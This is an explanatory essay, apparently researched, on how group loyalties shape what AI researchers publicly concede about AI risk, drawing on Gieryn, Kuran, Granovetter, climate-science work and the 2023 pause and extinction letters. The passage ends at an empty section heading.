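# Coalition pressure and what AI researchers publicly concede about AI risk

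## What counts as a concession, and how a group can discourage one

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much current systems can do, how fast they will improve and how much harm they may cause. Many have taken a public position on these questions, and they work with people who share it and depend on them for invitations, references, jobs and grants. Such a researcher may suffer for saying that a rival was right about something, even when the point is small and true. Coalition pressure is the expected social, professional or political harm to someone who says something that helps a rival group or hurts their own.

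It is hard to tell whether coalition pressure changes what AI researchers say in public, because a person who keeps quiet under pressure looks much like a person who has nothing to admit. Most of the methods for distinguishing them come from older work on riots, revolutions, elections and climate science.

### The camps

A camp is an informal group of people who share a position on AI, defend one another and look to outsiders like one side. People rarely announce that they belong to one.

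The AI safety camp consists of researchers and advocates chiefly concerned with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The safety camp's best-known scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural-network methods behind current systems. The AI ethics camp is chiefly concerned with present harms, such as biased decisions in policing and hiring, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, is a prominent member. Capability sceptics think current AI methods can do, or will soon do, much less than their makers say. They share a judgement about technology rather than a cause, so a capability sceptic may also belong to the AI ethics camp or to no camp.

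*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, divides the debate differently. Its "doomsayers" and "reformers" correspond roughly to AI safety and AI ethics, and it adds "warriors", who argue from national security and competition with China. It gives capability sceptics no faction of their own. Its most useful observation is that people reveal their faction by their vocabulary, with some talking of safety, some of ethics or integrity, and some of security. The essay openly sides with the reformers. It dismisses the doomsayers' "hype about hypothetical existential risks" but grants a paragraph later that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios out of hand.

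Many researchers fit none of these groups. A researcher can expect very capable systems soon, think extinction unlikely and worry most about unemployment. Many others work on medical imaging or translation and have never spoken publicly about risk. In practice, a camp's "admissions" come from its visible members, who may not be representative of the field.

### Four answers to unwelcome evidence

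Suppose a researcher wrote in 2019 that no language model would pass a bar examination before 2040, and a model passes one in 2023. The researcher can respond in roughly four ways.

A full concession is a public statement that one's earlier claim was wrong or that an opponent's claim was right: "I said 2040, it took four years, and the people who called me too pessimistic were right." A partial concession accepts the opponent's fact but denies that it matters to the wider dispute: "It passed, but these exams reward memory, so we have learned nothing about danger." A restatement answers the evidence by saying that others misunderstood the original claim or that it meant something else: "I was talking about practising law, never about sitting exams." Silence means that the researcher writes about other things that month and does not return to the forecast.

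A researcher who warned that a disaster would happen by a certain year has the same four options if the year passes without it.

None of the four is dishonest in itself. The fact granted in a partial concession may really be irrelevant. Readers do misunderstand forecasts, so a restatement can be accurate, and a reader can check whether the original text supports the narrower reading. Silence is the hardest to interpret. It is informative only when the person had an obvious reason to speak, such as a direct question or a long record of commenting on that kind of result.

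A concession is informative about coalition pressure when the speaker's own allies would rather not have heard it. A sceptic who grants that chatbots write fluent English concedes nothing, since no camp denies it.

### Speech, belief and membership

Pressure can change what people say without changing what they privately think. It can also change what they sincerely believe, so that their public and private opinions still match. Finally, it can affect who joins or leaves a camp, which is easy to overlook because no individual has to change what they say or believe.

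Suppose a camp has 100 members, of whom 20 doubt one of its central claims. If 15 of the doubters leave because the group has become unpleasant, the share who hold the claim rises from 80 per cent to 94 per cent, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. A confidential survey of the remaining 85 would find a sincere near-consensus, but an outsider could learn nothing from it about whether the claim is true, and an investigator would have to find the 15 who left.

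### Boundary work

A group can discourage agreement with its rivals by persuading others that the rivals are not proper scientists. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this practice boundary work, the effort by scientists to mark some people or claims as scientific and others as not. Philosophers had long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn, a sociologist, asked how scientists draw the line in practice and how doing so gains them authority, jobs, public money and freedom from interference.

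Gieryn's opening case is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of research. Tyndall presented science as empirical and practically useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against engineers, who had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from professors. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Science is both things, and Tyndall picked the description that suited each opponent. An AI researcher can likewise do boundary work while believing everything they say.

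Gieryn distinguishes three purposes. Expansion means trying to take over territory that another profession claims, as Tyndall did with the Church's authority over natural events. Monopolization, which later writers usually call expulsion, shuts out rivals who also claim to be scientists, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Protection of autonomy keeps outsiders from regulating the work by placing the blame for its consequences elsewhere. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel argued that basic university research contributed very little to the leak of technology, but also reminded legislators that American technological leadership rested on that research.

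All three have counterparts in arguments about AI. A computer scientist may say that only people who build these systems can judge their social effects. Another may call a rival's worry science fiction. A developer may say that responsibility for misuse lies with whoever deploys the model. Gieryn expected the style to appear in disputes between specialties and theoretical orientations within science, and AI had such disputes well before the present camps formed. *Thinking science with thinking machines* (Hoffman, 2015) reports fieldwork from 2004 to 2007 in two AI laboratories in the same department of an American university. One built programs that reason by analogy and relied mostly on federal grants. The other built tools for information search and had ties to industry. Each had an idea of "real AI" that excluded the other's work. Hoffman also notes that separate lab spaces let members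 compare themselves with the other lab without its members hearing the unflattering parts.

Gieryn's account of phrenology shows most clearly how expulsion affects concessions. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, and in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh the public regarded their leader, George Combe, as a man of science. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude him from science. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. An anatomist who did so would have risked the standing that made his endorsement valuable. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly because most of them had already expressed contempt for phrenology. Both men had a point, and the argument could go on indefinitely.

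Both sides also avoided full concessions. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual appetite and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton measured it and found the opposite. Combe answered that Hamilton's figures were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. His answer was almost purely a restatement. The anatomists kept Combe out of a university chair and phrenologists out of lecture halls, but some ideas they found useful from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, passed into respectable physiological psychology.

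Phrenology was wrong about skulls, and the anatomists were right to reject it. Being expelled does not make a group's claims more credible. But an anatomist who agreed with Combe would have faced the same penalty for crossing the boundary between the two groups even if Combe had been right, so outsiders cannot treat the absence of defectors as strong evidence of which side is right.

### Preference falsification

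In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone and yet looked inevitable afterwards. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress it. Kuran's explanation is that people falsify their preferences, stating a public view that differs from their private one because they expect social penalties. He defines the private view as the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

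In his model a person chooses a public position *y*, given a private position *x*, to get the most from two things added together:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputation, which grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is integrity, which shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. The sum omits the effect of one person's statement on the final outcome because Kuran assumes it is negligible.

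In a simple version, a researcher's private view determines how much public support the rivals need before the researcher sides with them. Let 0 stand for the camp's official line and 1 for the rivals' view. Let *x* be the researcher's private position on that scale, and *S* the share of colleagues the researcher expects to side with the rivals in public. If reputation and integrity both grow linearly and count equally, siding with the rivals is worth *S* + *x* and keeping to the official line is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The researcher switches once *S* exceeds 1 − *x*. A researcher at 0.8, mostly persuaded by the other side, will keep to the official line until they expect more than a fifth of colleagues to side with the rivals in public.

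If the weight of reputation doubles, the condition becomes S > (3 − 2x) / 4, and the same researcher waits until S reaches 35 per cent, even though their private view has not changed. For a colleague at 0.3, who mostly agrees with the official line, the doubling lowers the switching point from 70 per cent to 60. Strong social rewards delay the first honest admissions and then, once a majority has formed, lead people to make admissions they do not believe. A long run of public agreement is therefore no better a measure of private opinion than the silence before it.

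Two of Kuran's assumptions fit AI research imperfectly. The first is that people earn no reputation for positions between the two parties, because parties treat free-thinking members harshly. Researchers with mixed views may recognise this experience, but their field also has journals and employers that reward independence. The second is that one person's statement has a negligible effect, which is not true of a famous scientist's. A scientist who expects to influence governments has a reason to choose words for their effect, apart from any fear of colleagues. The historical evidence is also ambiguous, because hidden dissent and rapid changes of sincere opinion would both produce a sudden collapse of public support.

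### Ten researchers and their thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when each person's decision depends on how many others have acted. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His example is a crowd of 100 in a square, on the edge of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a smaller group and a milder act.

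Ten researchers in one camp privately accept a point that favours its rivals. Each will say so in public once a certain number of the others have, and that threshold is 0 for the first researcher, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first speaks unprompted, which is enough for the second to speak, and those two are enough for the third. After ten rounds all ten have spoken. This is a preference cascade, a rapid run of public admissions in which each one makes the next easier.

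If the second person has just applied for a grant and now wants two colleagues to speak first, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. The first person speaks, but nobody follows because nobody has a threshold of 1. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten people still hold the same view as before.

In general, the number of speakers in the next round equals the number of people whose threshold is at or below the current number of speakers. Granovetter writes this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r is the proportion who have acted and F gives the proportion of people with thresholds up to a given level. The process stops when F(r) = r. The average threshold is a poor guide to where it stops. If all ten researchers had a threshold of 1, they would be far less reluctant on average than either group above, but none of them would speak because nobody would go first.

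Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report on his two nearly identical crowds. One report would describe a crowd of radicals, and the other a demented troublemaker with a group of solid citizens looking on. He warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Among AI researchers, a camp's lone public dissenter may be the only member who holds the view or one of ten who do, and the public record looks the same in both cases.

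A single departure can also restart the stalled group. If the most reluctant of the ten, with threshold 9, leaves the field and no longer cares what anyone in it thinks, that person's threshold drops to 0. Two people now speak unprompted, which satisfies the two with threshold 2, and the number speaking rises from two to four, then six, eight and ten. This possibility is relevant to the 2026 resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after which colleagues voiced agreement in public. But the model does not show that any particular run of statements was a cascade, since people may also speak in quick succession because they all read the same news.

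### Silence, and wrong guesses about colleagues

Granovetter's researchers can count the speakers, but real people have to guess how much support a view has among those who have not spoken. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people make this guess by watching those around them, and that they do so because they fear isolation. She took this motive from Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote of people "more frightened of isolation than of committing an error". AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, a university summary of the theory, traces it to a puzzle in the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions but expectations about who would win changed sharply.

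In a spiral of silence, people who think their opinion is losing ground speak less. Their silence makes the other side look larger than it is, which gives others who share their opinion more reason to keep quiet. Preference falsification requires people to state a view they do not hold, whereas a spiral of silence only requires them to say nothing.

Such a process can leave a group in pluralistic ignorance, where most members wrongly believe that most others hold a view. In the AURA Lab summary's workplace example, staff with private doubts about a new initiative nod along, and each takes the others' silence as agreement. Support then looks unanimous even though a substantial share of the office has reservations.

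False consensus is a different error, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers privately think a risk deserves serious attention. If researchers on both sides typically guess that only 30 think so, the group is in pluralistic ignorance, and most of the 60 wrongly think they are in the minority. If the 60 instead guess 80 and the other 40 guess 35, each side is overestimating its own support, which is false consensus. The difference matters for coalition pressure because pluralistic ignorance makes people quieter than the facts warrant, while false consensus makes them bolder. Telling the two apart requires asking the same people for both their own view and their estimate of everyone else's, and surveys of AI researchers have begun to include both questions.

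### Sincere bias

The pressures described so far affect what people say, but identity-protective reasoning affects what they believe. People sincerely judge evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group. The idea is chiefly associated with Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studied why Americans with different politics disagree about factual risks such as climate change. He argues that one person's opinion about the climate makes no difference to the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends and the trust of neighbours. Somebody who slightly favours the group's view when reading evidence therefore loses almost nothing by being wrong and gains a good deal by agreeing with the group.

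Kuran leaves an individual's influence on the outcome out of his equation for the same reason. But Kuran's dissenter knows their private view and sacrifices some integrity by hiding it. In Kahan's account, the person hides nothing, because their view shifted while they were weighing the evidence.

Training may not help much. Kahan and his colleagues found that people with stronger numerical skills split further along party lines when interpreting a table of figures about gun control, apparently because they were better at finding the reading they wanted. Attempts to replicate that result have had mixed success. Unlike the public, experts working in their own field are also corrected by experiments, which tend to fail when a researcher's beliefs about a model are wrong. This correction is strongest for claims an experiment can settle this year and weakest for claims about AI systems that don't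 exist yet, where camp members disagree most.

### A measured precedent from climate science

The closest thing to a measurement of experts shading their public statements comes from climate research. In 2013, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues asked in *Climate change prediction* whether climate scientists had exaggerated, as their critics said. They compared past projections with what later happened, relying mainly on reviews by other researchers.

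The projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected an average sea-level rise of under 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range, and Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost might release. Some projections were too high, including those for warming and sea-level rise in the IPCC's first report. From the reviews, Brysse and colleagues concluded that the more recent reports had been about right or too mild, and they called the tendency to be too mild "erring on the side of least drama".

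They argued that a wish to avoid mistakes would not explain the pattern, since it should produce errors on both sides. They suggested that the scientific ideal of restraint, reinforced by outside attacks, had made one kind of mistake more frightening than the other. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, another government scientist hinted at "Chicken Little" research, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur in the winter of 2010 to 2011.

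Brysse and colleagues try to separate professional habit from political pressure by examining a dispute in which no industry or votes were at stake. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and some said openly that they preferred less astonishing causes. Brysse and colleagues reason that if scientists avoid drama even in such a dispute, hostile critics cannot be the whole explanation for climate scientists' caution.

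The paper's interviews, conducted between 2008 and 2011, come closest to showing a gap between private and public views. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many scenarios in recent IPCC projections "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underemphasised the extreme possibilities. He pointed to industry's vilification of Ben Santer, lead author on a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

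This evidence is only suggestive. The quantities the paper reviews were under-predicted, but, as its authors say, they are a small part of all climate projections. They also grant that there may be other causes, such as a climate system that changes faster than models based on its past behaviour can follow. The social cause is their hypothesis, and it rests on a handful of recollections, some of them second-hand. The case they examine most closely is the IPCC's 2007 projection of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. The IPCC authors left out any speeding-up of the flow of the polar ice sheets because they had no reliable way to estimate it, and several of them told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. A reader can't tell from the published number whether they left it out for that ordinary scientific reason or out of timidity.

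The comparison with AI is also limited because observers could check sea-level projections against tide gauges and satellites within a few years, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction that way. The direction of any bias is less predictable in AI too, because a member of the AI safety camp may lose standing with allies by sounding too calm, and a capability sceptic may lose it by sounding impressed.

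In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) describe a similar risk in which people and institutions fail to deal with existential threats from AI because they cannot discuss them well. They give four possible causes: too many false alarms, a link between opinions on AI and political parties, secrecy about dangerous information, and the association with science fiction. They cite the climate paper on the fear of seeming alarmist. As a remedy, they propose measuring whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their honest views to each other and to the public. They had no such measurements in 2020 and presented the problem as a scenario to guard against.

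### Other reasons for saying nothing

Before anyone blames coalition pressure for a missing concession, four duller explanations need a hearing.

Researchers may say different things in public because they have different evidence. An engineer who has tested an unreleased model and a professor who has used only the public version can reasonably disagree about what AI can do. Researchers may also have different values. Two of them might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent, but one may think this justifies halting the work while the other gives more weight to the patients who would go without new medicines. An employer or a contract may also forbid a researcher from making a statement, or the researcher may have chosen a message for its effect on the audience.

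The last possibility, that a researcher simplifies to get a message across, is the hardest to separate from coalition pressure. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described it from his own experience. He said that scientists owe the public the whole truth with all its caveats, but they also want to reduce the danger, and for that they need media coverage, so they "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Critics often stop quoting him there, as if he had recommended exaggeration, but he went on to say that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both. A researcher who simplifies for this reason is not afraid of anyone, but their public statements still differ from their private opinions.

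Three kinds of observation help distinguish between these explanations: what people say anonymously, what they say after leaving a job, and what they do when a test whose terms they accepted beforehand goes against them.

| Explanation | Anonymous answers | After leaving the employer | An agreed test goes against the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition pressure on speech | Move towards the rival camp | Change little while friends and allies stay the same | Accepts the result privately, hedges in public |
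| Identity-protective reasoning | Match public statements | Change slowly, if at all | Finds fault with the test afterwards |
| Different evidence | Match public statements | Change little | View moves as promised |
| Different values | Match public statements | Change little | View of the facts moves, view of the right policy stays |
| Employer or legal limits | Change on topics that touch the employer | Change once the legal duties end | No clear prediction |
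| Chosen message | Differ in emphasis and caveats | Change little while the person's goal stays the same | Accepts the result, may not publicise it |

Anonymity is the most direct of the three, since it approximates the secret ballot by which Kuran defines a private view. But fear of an employer and fear of one's friends produce the same shift in answers. A well-designed survey can separate them by asking about something on which the camp has a firm position and the employer has no stake. Anonymity also can't reveal how pressure affected doubters who left the camp before the survey began, or members who have sincerely persuaded themselves of the camp's view.

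People who leave a job often keep the same friends. If what they say then changes, that suggests the employer had been influencing them, rather than the camp. Sometimes they join a new circle that welcomes criticism of the old employer. Their new statements are then also made under pressure, so an observer has no particular reason to think them more candid than the old ones.

An agreed test requires more preparation. The parties must find a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute, and write down in advance which result would support which side. If someone then changes position about as much as they promised, they were probably disagreeing over evidence. Someone who finds a flaw in the method only after losing may be protecting an identity. But tests do have flaws, and a critic who explains exactly what is wrong and proposes a better version deserves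 more patience than one who only restates their position. The cruxes that researchers can test this way mostly concern what a system can do within a year or two. For the larger claims about loss of control, the parties can usually test only for an early sign of it, and they must first agree that it is one.

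## The 2023 open letters and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The AI safety and AI ethics camps had criticised each other for years, but few people outside the field noticed until two open letters appeared in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Safety organisations wrote both letters, and some of the angriest replies came from researchers who had long warned the public about AI.

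### The letters and the first replies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter raised its concerns in four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. The AI ethics camp is also concerned about propaganda and jobs, and its members work on several of the policies the letter called for, such as independent audits and liability for harm. The letter later passed 31,000 signatures.

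Much of the dispute began with a footnote to the letter's opening sentence, where the institute cited twelve works to support its claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title expresses their view that a language model strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. They had warned about biased training data, environmental harm and people's readiness to find meaning in fluent text, none of which depends on a machine that rivals human intelligence.

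Researchers whose work the letter cited objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained of "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute) and added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Bender called some of the claims "unhinged". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the *Stochastic Parrots* authors published a joint response on 31 March. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarises the critics' main argument as being that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and passed over harms the AI industry was already causing.

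Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation implied only that the cited researchers endorsed the footnoted sentence. That defence doesn't quite work, because the sentence contains the phrase about human-competitive intelligence, which the parrots authors were very unlikely to endorse. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) was more conciliatory. The staff wrote that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were "deeply concerning", and said of their expectation that human-level AI might come early: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

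Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another of the cited researchers, objected for a different reason. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), she and Bucknall had argued that present-day AI could make other existential risks worse, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her position fit neither camp, because she took existential risk seriously but rejected the letter's account of its source.

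The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence stated that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories that day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both recently become alarmed about AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

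The organisers explained that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts to know how many others shared those concerns. In effect, they were trying to end pluralistic ignorance among their colleagues. Granovetter's hypothetical group stalls when nobody will go first, and publishing 350 names at once solves that problem. They also wrote in the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice and still seem respectable.

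The list does not show how many signatories had been holding back, since some had warned about advanced AI for years. The sentence was also easy to sign. It contained no probability, date or policy, so two signatories could disagree about nearly everything else, and the company heads promised nothing by adding their names. Signing the pause letter committed people to more, but pranksters had added false names to that list, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping.

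### Charges about seriousness and motive

Both camps then did the kind of boundary work Gieryn described. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the safety camp's claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Bristow and colleagues collected many more examples. Some ethics researchers described the fear of extinction as a fetish or said it contained nothing of value. Others traced the safety camp's ideas to eugenics and grouped its intellectual ancestors under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements.

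Safety advocates were dismissive in a different way, treating their critics' subject as minor. They described the critics' concerns as "pet issues" of one political side, or as complaints about status. Some compared work on biased algorithms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They seldom said that ethics researchers were outside science, as the anatomists had said of the phrenologists. Calling the subject minor was easier to do politely, but was probably no more pleasant for the researchers to hear.

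The word "safety" became contested. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls it a boundary object, a term that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Reserving "safety" for extinction implies, perhaps unintentionally, that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software is not a safety problem.

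Elon Musk's ties to the letter raised suspicion about its motives. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, PC Gamer reported, making it that year's largest listed donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he signed the letter, which asked OpenAI, among others, to stop. In July 2023 he announced a competitor, xAI. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in the drafting. A donor's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, distributes downloadable AI models and might lose business under strict controls, but that would be an equally poor argument against what she said.

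The broader charge was that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and by drawing regulators' attention to distant problems. That would fit with the three company heads signing the statement, but less well with Meta's absence, since Meta also promoted itself as a leader in AI. Meta's leaders may simply have thought the statement was false, though.

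Honest disagreement can produce these accusations of dishonesty even without coalition pressure. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the camps disagree most deeply about the chance that AI systems will escape human control, which most of the safety camp thinks is real and most of the ethics camp thinks is negligible. Someone who sincerely thinks the chance is negligible will wonder why a rich executive keeps talking about it, and self-interest is the obvious guess. People who think it is large will find it hard to see why an intelligent colleague would dismiss it, and may conclude that the motive is political. But once the accusations are common, they make it harder to agree with the other side, because a researcher who grants one of its points appears to vouch for people whom colleagues regard as frauds or ideologues.

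### Costly claims and who granted them

Members of the ethics camp risked most by granting that future AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. They also took a risk by saying that people who warn of this are sincere, or that their warnings have not taken attention away from present harms. Members of the safety camp risked most by granting that talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. They also had reason to avoid saying that such talk had failed to move the public.

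A few people with ties to AI ethics did accept that the risk of extinction from AI warranted a global effort. Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has published on AI ethics. Croak's signature is weak evidence of independence, because other senior Google executives also signed and her employer evidently did not object. Kasirzadeh was at a university, so her signature is somewhat more informative. But neither had publicly led the criticism of extinction warnings, so neither had to retract anything to sign.

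Bristow and colleagues, who were trying to mediate the dispute, acknowledged the corporate benefit most plainly. They say that the existential risk narrative has value to corporations whether or not it is true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticises much of the distraction argument but grants that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms. The concession is partial, because the paper expresses doubt that talk of existential risk is what made those executives prominent.

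*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which holds that good AI governance requires public engagement, conceded that messages centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. The paper tested alternatives on 1,063 respondents and argues that concern rose more when messages dealt with nearer harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health. Someone can concede this point about persuasion and remain just as worried about extinction. The finding also gives safety advocates a reason to talk about jobs in public whatever they fear most in private, so a future change in their emphasis may reflect a choice of message rather than a change of mind.

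Other concessions were easy to make. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both said that present harms deserve serious work, which almost nobody on the safety side denies. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety went further and endorsed policies from the AI Now Institute, a research group on the ethics side. It agreed that developers should be legally liable for harm their systems cause and that people should be able to override an AI system's decisions. It also said it hoped to build a broad coalition, so the endorsement helped its own campaign.

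### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers have tested only one charge in this dispute with experiments, the claim that attention to hypothetical AI harms distracts from existing ones. Two people who made this claim were describing effects on institutions. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that a ghost story was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini said that October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention.

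*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of existential risk must increase hype and investment, which must then draw effort away from today's harms. An obvious alternative to the first step is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. The second step doesn't necessarily follow either, because an AI boom could also bring more money to AI's critics.

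The events of 2023 give limited support to the claim that the letters drew attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also increased its yearly support for the research institute that Gebru founded. Google searches for prominent ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the letters. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British summit covered subjects related to existential danger. None of this settles the question, because interest in AI in general was growing, and work on present harms could have received more money than before but less than it would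 have without the letters.

An experiment can deal with that problem, at least for individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses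 in advance.

The extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. If the distraction claim were right about individuals, these ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

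One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it was more likely due to chance.

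The experiments have two important limits. Participants saw a few headlines once, while the critics were concerned about months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying at once, but legislators with limited time and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose, and the critics were complaining about those choices. Hoes stated the result modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risk was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

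Hoes showed little sign of wanting to help the safety camp. When she announced the paper on social media, she called the existential worry "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed her finding but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious", and reasoned that any bias she had must have been against the safety camp. That seems right, and it makes the result somewhat more credible. Welcoming the finding required no concession from the post's author, because it favoured the safety side.

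It is uncertain whether Mitchell, Gebru, Bender or Buolamwini changed their own wording afterwards. The charge that dramatic stories about AI distract from current harms has survived in the wider literature. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, from November 2025, still lists it among the standing criticisms of such stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding and regulation.

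Whittaker and Buolamwini were already talking about regulation, resources and legislators in 2023, so that narrower version is not a later retreat to an untested claim. The best available evidence, however, contradicts critics who still tell audiences that the public has stopped caring about bias.

### Who writes with whom

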